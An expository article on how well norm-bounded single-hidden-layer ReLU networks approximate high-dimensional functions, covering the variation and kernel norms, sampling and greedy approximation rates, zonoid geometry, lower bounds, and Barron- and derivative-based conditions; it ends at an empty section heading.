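# How well norm-bounded single-hidden-layer neural networks approximate functions in high dimension

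## What is the curse of dimensionality, and what is the norm of an infinitely wide network?

A neural network with one hidden layer is among the simplest machine-learning models that can represent nonlinear functions. It takes an input x made of d numbers, passes it through m simple units called neurons, and takes a weighted sum of their outputs. With enough neurons, such a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. But it may need enormous weights or an enormous number of neurons or training examples, and this risk grows with d. Much of the modern theory estimates these requirements from a single number that depends on the target function, called its variation norm.

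### The curse of dimensionality

Suppose all anyone knows about a function f on the unit cube in d dimensions is that it is Lipschitz with constant 1: between two points, its value changes by at most the distance between them. An obvious way to approximate f is to chop the cube into cells of side ε and record the value of f at the centre of each. The number of cells is (1/ε)^d. With ε = 0.1 the count looks like this:

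| Input dimension d | Cells of side 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 |
| 100 | 10^100 |

At d = 10, a dataset of a billion examples leaves at least 90% of the cells empty. The method also needs more cells than this count suggests. The corner of a cell lies ε√d/2 from its centre, so at d = 100 and ε = 0.1, a recorded value can be off by 0.5. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 at d = 100, the cells need sides of 0.02, and it takes about 10^170 of them to fill the cube.

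No method can do better without more information about f. For example, f could have a cone of height ε/2 and slope 1 in every cell, with a separate coin toss deciding whether each cone points up or down. This f is still Lipschitz with constant 1, and its values in one cell carry no information about any other. To get an error below ε/2 at every point, a method has to evaluate f in all (1/ε)^d cells. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) cites a lower bound of order ε^(−d) on the number of samples needed to learn a Lipschitz function to within ε, when d is at least 2. *Regularity of Second-Order Elliptic PDEs in Spectral Barron Spaces* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same order for the amount of computation classical grid methods need to solve a differential equation in d dimensions. The curse of dimensionality is this exponential growth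 in d, whether in neurons, weights or samples.

Smoother functions take fewer terms to approximate, but for any fixed smoothness the number of terms still grows exponentially with d. A function f has smoothness β if its derivatives up to order β exist and are bounded (a Lipschitz function corresponds roughly to β = 1). Classical expansions in polynomials, splines or waves then need about ε^(−d/β) terms. For β = 2 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, this is 10^5 terms at d = 10 and 10^50 at d = 100. To keep the exponent from growing with d, β has to grow in proportion to d. Barron (1993) points out in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* that even at β = d/2 the expansions use exponentially many parameters, which makes them impractical when d is large.

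### From a sum of neurons to an integral

A network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = η₁ max(w₁·x + b₁, 0) + … + η_m max(w_m·x + b_m, 0).

Each neuron max(w·x + b, 0) is zero on one side of the hyperplane w·x + b = 0 and rises linearly on the other. The function max(u, 0) is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The vector w and the number b are a neuron's hidden weights and η is its output weight, so the network has m(d + 2) adjustable numbers.

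Doubling w and b doubles the neuron's output, and halving the output weight η undoes the change. The size of the output weights is therefore meaningful only once the scale of the hidden weights is fixed. A convenient choice is to scale every pair (w, b) to length 1 and take the inputs from a ball of radius 1. The possible neurons then form a sphere V in d + 1 dimensions.

Now picture V as a surface on which the network places m point weights, an amount η_j (positive or negative) at the location (w_j, b_j). Nothing forces the weight to sit at isolated points. One can smear it over the surface and replace the sum with an integral:

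f(x) = ∫ max(w·x + b, 0) dμ(w, b).

Here μ is a signed measure, which assigns a weight to each region of V. The formula represents f as an integral, in effect a network with infinitely many neurons. A finite network with m neurons is the case where μ is concentrated at m points.

### The variation norm

The total variation of μ is its positive weight plus the absolute value of its negative weight. Formally, it is the supremum of ∫ g dμ over all continuous functions g on V with values between −1 and 1, since the g that maximizes the integral would equal 1 wherever the weight is positive and −1 wherever it is negative. For m spikes at distinct locations, the total variation is |η₁| + … + |η_m|.

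The same function usually has many representations, and they differ in total variation. On the interval from −1 to 1,

x = max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0),

with a total weight of 2. But it is equally true there that

x = ½ max(x + 1, 0) − ½ max(1 − x, 0).

After scaling the hidden weights of these two neurons to length one, each output weight has size √2/2, and the total is √2. So it makes sense to ask for the cheapest representation. The variation norm of f, which Bach writes γ₁(f), is the smallest total variation among all signed measures that represent f:

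γ₁(f) = inf { total variation of μ : f(x) = ∫ max(w·x + b, 0) dμ(w, b) for all inputs x }.

If f has a representation, some measure attains this minimum because V is closed and bounded. If f has no representation, its norm is infinite. Bach calls the set of functions with finite norm F₁, so the norm is also called the "F₁ norm".

A finite network is already an integral representation of itself. Its variation norm is therefore at most the sum of its absolute output weights, and possibly less, if some other arrangement of neurons does the job more cheaply. The number of neurons does not come into it. A network made of a million copies of one neuron, each with output weight one millionth, has norm at most 1. Compare the two-neuron network

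1000 max(x, 0) − 1000 max(x − 0.001, 0),

which climbs from 0 to 1 as x moves from 0 to 0.001 and stays there. Its norm is about 2000. No rearrangement brings that down, because a neuron of unit length can change the slope of a function by at most 1, and this function changes its slope by 1000 twice. A limit on the norm permits any number of neurons and forbids steep cancellations of this kind, unless the budget is large enough to pay for them.

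Siegel and Xu (2021) also define this norm geometrically in *Characterization of the Variation Spaces Corresponding to Shallow Neural Networks*. They take all neurons and their negatives, form every weighted average of finitely many of them, and add the limits of these averages. The norm of f is the smallest factor by which this set must be scaled to contain f. They prove that this definition agrees with the integral one when the set of neurons is compact, as it is for the unit-length neurons above. It follows from the geometric definition that the functions with variation norm at most δ are exactly the mean-square limits of finite networks whose absolute output weights sum to at most δ. The number δ is the norm budget, and "infinitely wide network" is shorthand for such a limit.

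### The kernel norm

The variation norm has a close relative that is much easier to compute with. Fix the uniform probability distribution τ on V, and allow only representations in which the weight has a density p with respect to τ:

f(x) = ∫ p(w, b) max(w·x + b, 0) dτ(w, b).

Such a representation has total variation ∫ |p| dτ. Squaring the density instead gives the kernel norm, Bach's γ₂ or "F₂ norm":

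γ₂(f)² = inf ∫ p(w, b)² dτ(w, b), over all densities p that represent f.

The norm γ₂(f) is never smaller than the variation norm γ₁(f). Jensen's inequality states that the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so (∫ |p| dτ)² ≤ ∫ p² dτ for every density p. The left-hand side is at least γ₁(f)², because p is one of the candidates in the definition of γ₁. Minimising the right-hand side over p and taking square roots gives γ₁(f) ≤ γ₂(f).

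The kernel norm can be infinite even when the variation norm is finite. A density p can imitate a single neuron by concentrating its weight on a small patch of V around that neuron. If the patch covers a millionth of the sphere, p has to equal a million there. Then ∫ |p| dτ is still 1, but the square root of ∫ p² dτ is 1000, and it grows without limit as the patch shrinks. Bach notes that a single neuron always has variation norm at most 1 but in general does not have a finite kernel norm.

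The word "kernel" comes from the similarity function

k(x, x′) = ∫ max(w·x + b, 0) max(w·x′ + b, 0) dτ(w, b).

For ReLU neurons, the kernel has a closed form, which is the product of the lengths of (x, 1) and (x′, 1), times [(π − φ) cos φ + sin φ], divided by 2π(d + 1), where φ is the angle between the two vectors. Standard kernel methods can therefore fit functions of small γ₂ without computing individual neurons. Another method, called random features, draws m hidden weight vectors at random from τ, keeps them fixed, and learns only the output weights, with a penalty on their squares. It approaches the kernel method as m grows.

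Fitting under a limit on γ₁ means choosing the neurons as well as their weights, which is computationally much harder. The inequality is useful in proofs because any approximation with kernel norm at most δ also has variation norm at most δ, so a rate proved for the kernel norm also holds for the variation norm. Bach's proofs rely on this step.

### Moving the inputs to a sphere

Bach does not prove his approximation results on the ball where the inputs live. He first moves the problem to a sphere, in two steps. The first absorbs the constant b. Append a 1 to the input, writing z = (x, 1), and put the hidden weights into one vector v = (w, b). Then w·x + b = v·z, and every neuron has the form max(v·z, 0). (If the inputs fill a ball of radius R, one appends R and replaces b with b/R.)

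The second step shrinks z to unit length. Since the ReLU scales along with its argument, the length of z comes out as a factor:

f(x) = √(‖x‖² + 1) · g(z/‖z‖), where g(u) = ∫ max(v·u, 0) dμ(v).

The same measure μ represents f on the ball and g on the sphere, so γ₁(f) is at most γ₁(g). In one dimension, the interval from −1 to 1 becomes a horizontal segment at height 1 above the origin. Moving each point of the segment straight towards the origin until it meets the unit circle gives the arc between 45 and 135 degrees. In d dimensions, the ball becomes a cap, the part of the sphere where the last coordinate is at least 1/√2.

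On the whole sphere, a neuron's output depends only on the angle between v and u. Rotating both vectors together therefore leaves the output unchanged, which makes it possible to use the counterpart of Fourier series for spheres. However, f determines g only on the cap. Bach extends g smoothly down to the equator, where it fades to zero, and mirrors it onto the other half with the same or the opposite sign, because his proofs need this symmetry. The extension is as smooth as f up to a constant that depends on d, which he doesn't specify. His rates therefore describe how the error shrinks as the budget grows, but not the error itself for a particular d and δ.

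### Three sources of error

A target with a small norm is good news for learning, but only for part of it. Let J(f) be the expected loss of a function f on a fresh example, and Ĵ(f) its average loss on the n training examples. Suppose that training under a norm budget δ returns a function f̂. Bach bounds the excess of J(f̂) over the best value that any function in F₁ can reach by a sum of three terms:

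- the approximation error, which is the excess loss of the best function within the budget, given unlimited data and perfect optimisation;
- the estimation error, which is twice the largest gap between Ĵ(f) and J(f) over all functions within the budget;
- the optimisation error, which is the amount by which Ĵ(f̂) exceeds the smallest training loss within the budget.

The bound comes from adding three inequalities. The expected loss of f̂ exceeds its training loss by at most the largest gap. Its training loss exceeds that of the best function within the budget by at most the optimisation error. The training loss of that best function exceeds its expected loss by at most the largest gap, which gives the factor of two because the gap has now been counted twice.

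Increasing the norm budget δ has opposite effects on the first two terms. It admits more functions, which lowers the approximation error but can raise the estimation error. In *Learning theory from first principles*, Bach (2020) derives a bound on the estimation error proportional to δ/√n when the hidden weights have a fixed scale and the loss is Lipschitz. This bound does not depend on the number of neurons.

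A small norm guarantees that a good network exists within the budget but doesn't provide a way to find it, so the optimisation error has to be analysed separately. Bach analyses a method that builds the network by adding one neuron at a time. For smooth losses, the training loss approaches its minimum at a rate of δ² divided by the number of steps. But each step requires finding the best possible new neuron, which is NP-hard for the ReLU, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Ordinary gradient training does not follow this scheme and usually sets no explicit norm budget, although weight decay, the common penalty on squared weights, acts on the same norm.

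### Where the norm comes from, and what "Barron norm" means

The idea grew out of approximation theory. In 1993 Barron showed that m sigmoidal neurons (smooth steps in place of ReLUs) reach a squared error of order 1/m for every function that meets a certain condition on its Fourier transform, with a bound on the sum of absolute output weights that does not depend on m. For the same class of functions, no fixed set of m basis functions can guarantee a squared error of smaller order than m^(−2/d). He also warned that the constant in front of 1/m can be exponentially large in d. Věra Kůrková and Marcello Sanguineti, whose 2001 work Bach cites for the term "variation norm", treated such bounds for general sets of building blocks, with the norm replacing Barron's constant. Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues (2006) extended the idea from approximation to training in *Convex Neural Networks*. They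 imagined a network that contains every possible hidden unit, so that only the output weights remain to learn, and penalised the sum of their absolute values. Training then becomes a convex problem, without spurious local minima, and for the loss function of support vector machines they proved that some optimal solution uses at most n + 1 neurons. Bach's 2014 preprint combined the two lines of work, with explicit rates for the ReLU and error bounds for finite data. Most later work cites the journal version, Bach (2017). Recent teaching material, such as Parhi's *A Function-Space Tour of Data Science* (2026), presents the variation norm as the standard measure of the total absolute output weight a shallow network needs to represent a function.

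Much of the literature uses the term "Barron norm" instead, and that term has several different definitions. Chen and colleagues list definitions based on the Fourier transform, on probability measures over neurons, and on the eigenfunctions of a differential operator.

The version with probability measures is the smallest possible average of |a|(‖w‖₁ + |b|), where a is a neuron's output weight, over all probability distributions of neurons whose average output is f. Siegel and Xu prove that on a bounded region it agrees with the variation norm up to a factor of order √d. The factor arises because ‖w‖₁ sums the absolute entries of w instead of taking its Euclidean length. They also compare the variation norm with the Radon BV seminorm, which measures a function's total bending. These two match up to constants that don't depend on d, if the function's linear part is ignored.

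The Fourier version, or spectral Barron norm of order k, integrates the size of the Fourier transform of f against the weight (1 + |ξ|)^k, where ξ is the frequency. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks*, show that a finite spectral norm of order 2 implies a finite Barron norm of the neuron type. *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) gives the corresponding inclusion for the variation norm. The converse fails even for a single ReLU neuron. Chen and colleagues prove that every function with a finite spectral norm of order 2 has continuous second derivatives. A ReLU neuron has a kink, so its spectral norm of order 2 is infinite, while its variation norm is at most 1.

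## How many neurons does a function with a given norm need?

A real network has only m neurons, and replacing an integral representation with a sum of m terms loses some accuracy. The error depends on the norm and on m, and a short random construction gives a bound that doesn't depend on the input dimension d.

### Sampling neurons at random

Let f have variation norm δ, and let μ be a signed measure on V that attains it, so that μ represents f and has total weight δ. Dividing the absolute value of μ by δ gives a measure of total weight 1, which is a probability distribution over neurons. Draw m neurons independently from this distribution, and let s_j be +1 or −1 according to the sign of μ at the j-th neuron. Then form the network

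f_m(x) = (δ/m) [s₁ max(w₁·x + b₁, 0) + … + s_m max(w_m·x + b_m, 0)].

Its absolute output weights sum to δ, so it stays within the norm budget.

At any fixed input x, each quantity δ s_j max(w_j·x + b_j, 0) is a random number whose mean is f(x), because the factor δ s_j undoes the division by δ and restores the sign. The network's output is the average of m such independent estimates, so its variance is 1/m times the variance of one of them. Since (w, b) has length 1 and x lies in the unit ball, a neuron's output is at most the length of (x, 1), which is at most √2. One estimate therefore has size at most √2 δ and variance at most 2δ², and

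expected value of (f_m(x) − f(x))² ≤ 2δ²/m.

The inequality still holds after averaging over x, for any distribution of inputs. At least one draw of the neurons has a mean squared error no larger than the average over all draws, so some network with m neurons has a root-mean-square error of at most √2 δ/√m.

For a function with norm δ = 5 and a target error of ε = 0.1, the ratio (δ/ε)² is 2,500. With the factor of 2 from the variance bound, 5,000 neurons are enough, whether d is 2 or 100. Only the size of each neuron grows with d, so the network has 60,000 adjustable numbers at d = 10 and 510,000 at d = 100. Halving the error takes four times as many neurons. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the size of the country.

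*Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-Widths* (Siegel and Xu, 2021) credits the argument to Bernard Maurey and its first use for neural networks to Barron. The argument requires only that the neurons be bounded, so it also works for other activations.

A small root-mean-square error still allows large errors at rare inputs. In *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU^k neural networks*, Yang and Zhou (2023) show that random sampling also controls the largest error over the ball. They first bound the expected largest error by the largest value of a sum of neurons with random signs. Because the ReLU never stretches distances, they can replace it with a linear function, which increases the bound by only a constant factor. The bound then depends on the length of a sum of m unit vectors with random signs, which is about √m because the cross terms cancel on average.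 Dividing by m gives an error of order δ/√m at every input at once, again with a constant that doesn't depend on d.

The sampling distribution comes from μ, so the neurons depend on f. This dependence is essential, as Barron's lower bound for fixed basis functions already indicated. For ReLU neurons, Siegel and Xu prove in *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Approximation Rate of Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) that approximation with m fixed basis functions has a worst-case error of at least order m^(−3/(2d)) over functions of norm 1. At d = 100, halving an error that falls at this rate takes about 10^20 times as many basis functions.

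### Adding one neuron at a time

Sampling requires the measure μ, which is usually unknown. The one-neuron-at-a-time method that Bach analyses for training, called the Frank–Wolfe or conditional gradient algorithm, can instead build a network from f itself. It starts from zero. At step t it computes the residual f − f_(t−1) and looks for the neuron whose average product with the residual is largest in absolute value. It gives this neuron an output weight of δ or −δ, whichever makes the product positive, and calls the result h_t. Then it mixes h_t into the network:

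f_t = (1 − 1/t) f_(t−1) + (1/t) h_t.

After m steps the network has at most m neurons and still has norm at most δ. To bound the error, write

f_t − f = (1 − 1/t)(f_(t−1) − f) + (1/t)(h_t − f)

and square both sides. The cross term is a positive multiple of the average product of f_(t−1) − f with h_t − f, and it cannot be positive. The reason is that f is itself a weighted average of neurons with output weights ±δ, so its average product with the residual is no larger than that of h_t, the best of them. Since h_t and f both have size at most √2 δ, the squared difference between them is at most 8δ². If e_t is the mean squared error after t steps, then

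e_t ≤ (1 − 1/t)² e_(t−1) + 8δ²/t²,

and induction gives e_m ≤ 8δ²/m.

For norm 5, this guarantees an error of at most 0.1 after 20,000 neurons. The constant is worse than with sampling because 8δ² is a crude bound on the difference between h_t and f, but the dependence on δ and m is the same. Bach uses the mixing weight 2/(t + 1) instead of 1/t, or searches for the best weight at every step, and gets a bound of the same order. He also describes a variant that refits the weights of all the neurons found so far after adding each one. Finding the best neuron at each step is NP-hard, as it is in training.

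### Why ReLU networks do slightly better

Independent draws can clump, with several nearly identical neurons in one part of V and none in another. To spread them out, one can divide V, which has dimension d, into m cells with a diameter h of order m^(−1/d) and sample within each cell in proportion to its weight. Only the differences between neurons in the same cell then contribute to the variance. These differences are of order h, so the error falls from m^(−1/2) to m^(−1/2−1/d). Makovoz was the first to observe that the exponent 1/2 can be improved for some networks, in his case with sigmoidal neurons.

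Siegel and Xu's refinement uses the shape of the neuron as well. In each cell they fix d + 1 neurons and approximate every other neuron in the cell by linear interpolation between them. Away from the kink the interpolation is almost exact, because there the neuron is either zero or linear in (w, b). Near the kink, in a strip of inputs of width about h, it is off by about h. The mean squared interpolation error is therefore about h² · h = h³, and its root is h^(3/2), or m^(−3/(2d)). Sampling only this remainder gives a total error of order

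m^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)).

The price is d + 2 neurons per cell instead of one, and a total output weight that exceeds δ by a constant factor.

### Zonoids and zonotopes

Bach had earlier used convex geometry to obtain the same exponent for the largest error rather than the mean squared error. He worked on the sphere in d + 1 dimensions, where a neuron has the form max(v·z, 0).

The support function of a convex set K maps a vector z to the largest value of y·z over all points y in K. For a unit vector z, this is how far K reaches in the direction z. The segment from the origin to a point t has the support function max(t·z, 0), which is exactly a neuron with output weight ‖t‖. The sum of two sets consists of all sums of a point from one and a point from the other, and its support function is the sum of their support functions. A network with m positive output weights is therefore the support function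 of a sum of m segments, which is called a zonotope. A cube is a sum of three segments, and in the plane, zonotopes are the polygons that are symmetric about a centre, with 2m sides when the m segments have different directions.

Zonoids, such as a disc, are the limits of zonotopes and correspond to infinitely many neurons with positive weight. A general function of finite variation norm also has negative weight, so it is the difference between the support functions of two zonoids.

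The largest gap between two support functions over all unit vectors equals the Hausdorff distance between the two sets, which is the smallest r for which each set lies within distance r of the other. Approximating a norm-bounded function at every input thus reduces to approximating zonoids by zonotopes with few segments. When d = 1, this means fitting polygons to curves. A regular polygon with 2m sides inscribed in a unit circle lies within 1 − cos(π/(2m)) of the circle, or about 1.23/m², so doubling the number of segments divides the error by about four.

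For higher dimensions, Bach relies on a theorem that Matoušek proved in 1996. Given any probability distribution on the sphere, the theorem provides C(d) ε^(−2d/(d+3)) points whose average of |v·z| matches the distribution's average to within ε for every z. Here C(d) depends only on d. Since max(u, 0) = (u + |u|)/2, the result carries over to ReLU neurons, and the leftover linear function takes only two more. A function of norm δ therefore needs

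m = C(d) ε^(−2d/(d+3))

neurons for a largest error of εδ. Solving for ε gives m^(−1/2−3/(2d)) again. Returning from the sphere to the ball multiplies the error by at most √2.

| Input dimension d | Exponent 1/2 + 3/(2d) | Factor by which m grows to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.515 | 3.8 |
| Limit as d grows | 0.5 | 4 |

The improvement over random sampling is large in one dimension and almost gone at d = 100.

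Matoušek's bound has an extra factor of √(log m) when d is 2 or 3. *Optimal Approximation of Zonoids and Uniform Approximation by Shallow Neural Networks* (Siegel, 2023) removes this factor, which settles the zonoid problem in every dimension up to constants. Siegel also proves the rate directly on the ball, with a network whose absolute output weights still sum to at most δ. The network's gradient also approximates the gradient of f, with maximum error of order m^(−1/2−1/(2d)). This is useful in scientific computing, where networks approximate solutions of differential equations.

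His proof starts with a network of N neurons, where N may be enormous, and removes neurons in rounds. Each round leaves the neurons with large weights alone and sorts most of the others into groups of three. In each group, the procedure deletes one of two neurons and doubles the weight of the other, while the third neuron absorbs any change in the total weight. Swapping the roles of the first two neurons flips the sign of the resulting error, so the procedure aims to choose signs so that the errors of different groups cancel at all inputs. Discrepancy theory, which studies such balancing problems, gives better signs than random choice would. It can use the fact that two nearby inputs lie on the same side of nearly all the neurons' hyperplanes. Each round removes at least 1/48 of the neurons and adds an error of order N^(−1/2−3/(2d)). The errors from successive rounds grow geometrically as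 N shrinks, so their sum is of the same order as the last one.

### Why no network can beat this rate

Bourgain and colleagues had already shown in 1989 that no zonotope approximates a ball with a better exponent. Bach points out that this does not settle the question for networks. A network can have negative output weights, so it can approximate the ball's support function by the difference between the support functions of two zonotopes.

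Siegel and Xu close this gap by constructing a large family of functions that are hard to approximate all at once. They choose about N^(d−1) directions on the sphere, at least about 1/N apart. Along each direction they place about N bumps side by side, each with width and height of order 1/N. Each bump varies only along its own direction. Its slope changes by a bounded total amount, so its variation norm is bounded. The mean square of a bump is its squared height times its width, about N^(−3). Siegel and Xu give the bumps an oscillating profile that makes them nearly orthogonal, meaning the average product of two different bumps is close to zero.

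This yields n = N^d functions, each with a root-mean-square size of about n^(−3/(2d)). Weighted combinations of them, with absolute weights that sum to at most 1, include at least 2^n functions that all lie at least a constant times n^(−1/2−3/(2d)) apart. All of them have bounded norm. But about m log m bits are enough to describe a network of m neurons to the required accuracy, if its weights are bounded. If such networks achieved a better exponent, they would have to tell apart more functions than their descriptions allow. (This way of counting functions is known as metric entropy.)

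Before this proof, the known limit on the exponent for ReLU networks in several dimensions was 1/2 + 2/d, which left open whether 1/2 + 3/(2d) could be improved. The new limit holds even if only the individual output weights are bounded, so that their sum can grow with m. Siegel extends it to networks with unrestricted weights, up to a power of log m. It is still unknown whether the logarithmic factor is necessary.

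### What "dimension-free" leaves out

A bound with a good exponent can still have a very large constant. Mhaskar and Mao (2023), in *Tractability of Approximation by General Shallow Networks*, call a bound "dimension independent" if the exponent of m stays above some positive number for every d. They call it "tractable" if the constant also grows at most polynomially with d. The sampling bound is tractable because its constant is √2. For the sharp rate, Mhaskar and Mao note that Siegel and Xu's proof does not provide tractable constants. Siegel and Xu warn that their constants "may be quite large", and Siegel leaves C(d) unspecified.

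This matters because the sharper exponent gains little when d is large. It improves on 1/√m by a factor of m^(3/(2d)), which for a million neurons is 7.9 at d = 10 and only 1.23 at d = 100. If the unknown constant is more than 1.23 times as large as the one in the sampling bound, then at d = 100 and a million neurons the older, simpler bound is stronger. The construction with cells gives a reason to expect large constants. Cutting a d-dimensional cube in half along every axis already makes 2^d cells, about 10^30 at d = 100, and with fewer neurons than that, the construction can spread them out very little. For practical widths in high dimension, the useful estimate is probably still δ/√m.

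The norm can also grow with the dimension d. The number of neurons in the sampling bound is proportional to δ², so raising the norm δ from 5 to 50 raises the bound for an error of 0.1 from 5,000 to 500,000 neurons. If the norm of a family of targets doubles with every added input, the bound grows like 4^d, so it suffers from the curse of dimensionality even though the exponent of m is unchanged.

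But a function can have a large norm without needing many neurons. The steep ramp has a norm of about 2000, so the sampling bound guarantees an error of 0.1 only with 800 million neurons, even though two neurons represent the ramp exactly.

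## Which functions have a small norm?

The sampling bound is useful only if the target's norm is finite and not too large. The definition gives no direct way to check this, because it takes a minimum over all integral representations of the target. A function with finite norm must be Lipschitz, since a neuron of unit length has slope at most 1 and a function of norm δ therefore has Lipschitz constant at most δ. Any function with a jump thus has infinite norm. Conditions that guarantee a finite norm are harder to derive. Barron's condition is based on the target's frequencies, and Bach's is based on its derivatives. An exact formula for the norm shows that some very simple functions have infinite norm.

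### Barron's condition on frequencies

The Fourier transform f̂ breaks a function into waves:

f(x) = ∫ f̂(ξ) e^(iξ·x) dξ.

Each wave varies only in the direction of ξ, and its frequency is the length |ξ|. Barron's condition of order k is that the spectral Barron norm of that order,

∫ (1 + |ξ|)^k |f̂(ξ)| dξ

is finite. Only the values of f on the unit ball matter, so one may extend f to the rest of space in whatever way makes the integral smallest. Barron's theorem for sigmoids needs order 1. DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks*, note that his approach carries over to the ReLU with order 2.

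The orders differ because the two kinds of neuron build a wave in different ways. Sigmoids, which are smoothed steps, have to add up to the wave's rises and falls, and these grow like |ξ|. ReLU neurons have to supply its changes of slope, and these grow like |ξ|². Lu and Zhang derive the ReLU case from Taylor's formula. Write u = ξ·x, which lies between −|ξ| and |ξ| on the unit ball. Then

e^(iu) = 1 + iu − ∫₀^|ξ| [e^(iβ) max(u − β, 0) + e^(−iβ) max(−u − β, 0)] dβ.

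The integral is already a sum of ReLU neurons. Their hidden weights (±ξ, −β) have length at most √2 |ξ|, and β runs over an interval of length |ξ| twice, so after rescaling the total weight is at most 2√2 |ξ|². The constant and the linear term add at most 1 + 2|ξ|. Summing over all the waves in f gives

γ₁(f) ≤ 2√2 ∫ (1 + |ξ|)² |f̂(ξ)| dξ.

The integral can depend on d, although the factor 2√2 does not. For the Gaussian f(x) = exp(−|x|²/2), the Fourier transform is the density of a standard normal vector in d dimensions, whose average squared length is d. The integral therefore lies between 1 + d and (1 + √d)², or between 101 and 121 at d = 100. The bound on the norm grows in proportion to d, and the number of neurons in the sampling bound grows like d². Narrowing the Gaussian to width σ multiplies every frequency by 1/σ, so the integral becomes roughly d/σ², or about d² when σ = 1/√d.

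The Gaussian is a favourable case because its transform is positive, so the waves never cancel at the origin. When waves do cancel, a bounded function can have an exponentially large integral. The function h(t) = (3 cos t − cos 3t)/(2√2) stays between −1 and 1, although the amplitudes of its two waves add up to √2. The product h(x₁)h(x₂)…h(x_d) also stays between −1 and 1, but the amplitudes of its waves add up to 2^(d/2), or about 10^15 at d = 100. This shows how Barron's constant can become useless, but it doesn't prove that the norm is large, because another extension of the function from the unit ball might have a smaller integral.

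A weaker condition is enough if the aim is only to use few neurons. *Sharp Uniform Approximation for Spectral Barron Functions by Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Ming and Yu, 2025) proves that order 1/2 allows m neurons to reach an error of order m^(−1/2), with a constant that doesn't grow with d. The proof builds each wave from step functions at finer and finer scales. But functions that satisfy this condition need not be Lipschitz, so their variation norm can be infinite. Like the steep ramp, they may need only a few neurons but very large weights.

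### Spherical harmonics and the numbers λ_k

Bach's condition replaces frequencies with derivatives. He bounds the kernel norm, and hence the variation norm, of the function g on the sphere.

For d = 1 the sphere is a circle, and g has a Fourier series whose degree-k part g_k is a combination of cos kθ and sin kθ. On higher-dimensional spheres, spherical harmonics replace these sines and cosines. A spherical harmonic of degree k is the restriction to the sphere of a homogeneous polynomial of degree k in d + 1 variables whose Laplacian (the sum of its second derivatives in each variable) is zero. The coordinates have degree 1, while u₁u₂ and u₁² − u₂² have degree 2. Every square-integrable function g on the sphere is a sum g₀ + g₁ + g₂ + …, where g_k is a spherical harmonic of degree k, and parts of different degrees are orthogonal.

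The harmonics are useful here because a neuron's output depends only on the angle between v and u. Suppose that

g(u) = ∫ p(v) max(v·u, 0) dτ(v).

Then g_k = λ_k p_k for every k, where λ_k is a number that depends only on k and d. Integrating against the neurons therefore rescales each degree separately.

On the circle this takes only a few lines to verify. Let p(φ) = cos kφ. The neuron at angle φ has the output max(cos(θ − φ), 0) at the input with angle θ. Substituting φ = θ − η gives

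g(θ) = (1/2π) ∫ cos k(θ − η) max(cos η, 0) dη.

Expanding cos k(θ − η) gives cos kθ cos kη + sin kθ sin kη. The sine term integrates to zero because it is odd in η, so g(θ) = λ_k cos kθ with

λ_k = (1/2π) ∫ cos η cos kη dη, for η from −π/2 to π/2.

For k = 0 the integral is 2, so λ₀ = 1/π. For k = 2 it is 2/3, so λ₂ = 1/(3π). For k = 4 it is −2/15, so λ₄ = −1/(15π). For every even k, |λ_k| = 1/(π|k² − 1|). For odd k, λ₁ = 1/4 and all the other coefficients are zero.

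Bach also derives a formula for higher dimensions. It implies that, for even k,

|λ_(k+2)| / |λ_k| = |k − 1| / (k + d + 2).

For k ≥ 2, the ratio equals 1 − (d + 3)/(k + d + 2). Once k is much larger than d, each step of two degrees shrinks λ_k by a fraction of about (d + 3)/k, so λ_k decays on the order of k^(−(d+3)/2). For d = 1, this is the k^(−2) decay found on the circle.

### How many derivatives are enough?

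To represent g, the density p must have the parts p_k = g_k/λ_k. Writing ‖g_k‖ for the root-mean-square size of g_k, the kernel norm is

γ₂(g)² = Σ ‖g_k‖² / λ_k²,

where the sum runs over the degrees with λ_k ≠ 0. Apart from constants, the terms are k^(d+3) ‖g_k‖². Differentiating a harmonic of degree k multiplies its size by roughly k. If g has β bounded derivatives, the sum of k^(2β) ‖g_k‖² is therefore finite. It controls the kernel norm as soon as 2β ≥ d + 3.

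This gives Bach's condition. The kernel norm is at most C(d)η if all derivatives up to some integer order of at least (d + 3)/2 are at most η in size. The smallest such order is 2 for d = 1, 7 for d = 10 and 52 for d = 100. Barron's condition leads to a threshold only half a derivative higher. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, his integral of order 2 is finite for every function with more than d/2 + 2 square-integrable derivatives.

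Bach doesn't specify C(d), but the ratio above shows how large the kernel norm can be. For a pattern of degree k with a root-mean-square size of 1, the kernel norm is 1/|λ_k|:

| Degree k | d = 1 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.4 | 98 | 2,600 |
| 4 | 47 | 1,400 | 270,000 |
| 10 | 310 | 75,000 | 3.2 × 10^9 |

These patterns are polynomials, so a function on the sphere with a moderate kernel norm at d = 100 must be close to a polynomial of very low degree. The variation norm can be much smaller than the kernel norm, especially for functions that vary in only a few directions.

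Fewer than (d + 3)/2 bounded derivatives are not enough to guarantee a bounded variation norm, although particular functions, such as a single neuron, can have a small norm with far fewer. This follows from the approximation rates. With m neurons, the error for functions of variation norm 1 is of order m^(−(d+3)/(2d)). For the class of functions with β bounded derivatives, DeVore and colleagues point out that the worst-case error of m neurons cannot fall faster than m^(−β/d). If β derivatives guaranteed a bounded variation norm, β/d would have to be at least (d + 3)/(2d), which again means β ≥ (d + 3)/2. Bach gives a function with about d/2 bounded derivatives and an infinite kernel norm, but that example doesn't establish the result for the variation norm, because the function varies in only one direction and its variation norm is finite.

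### The parity condition

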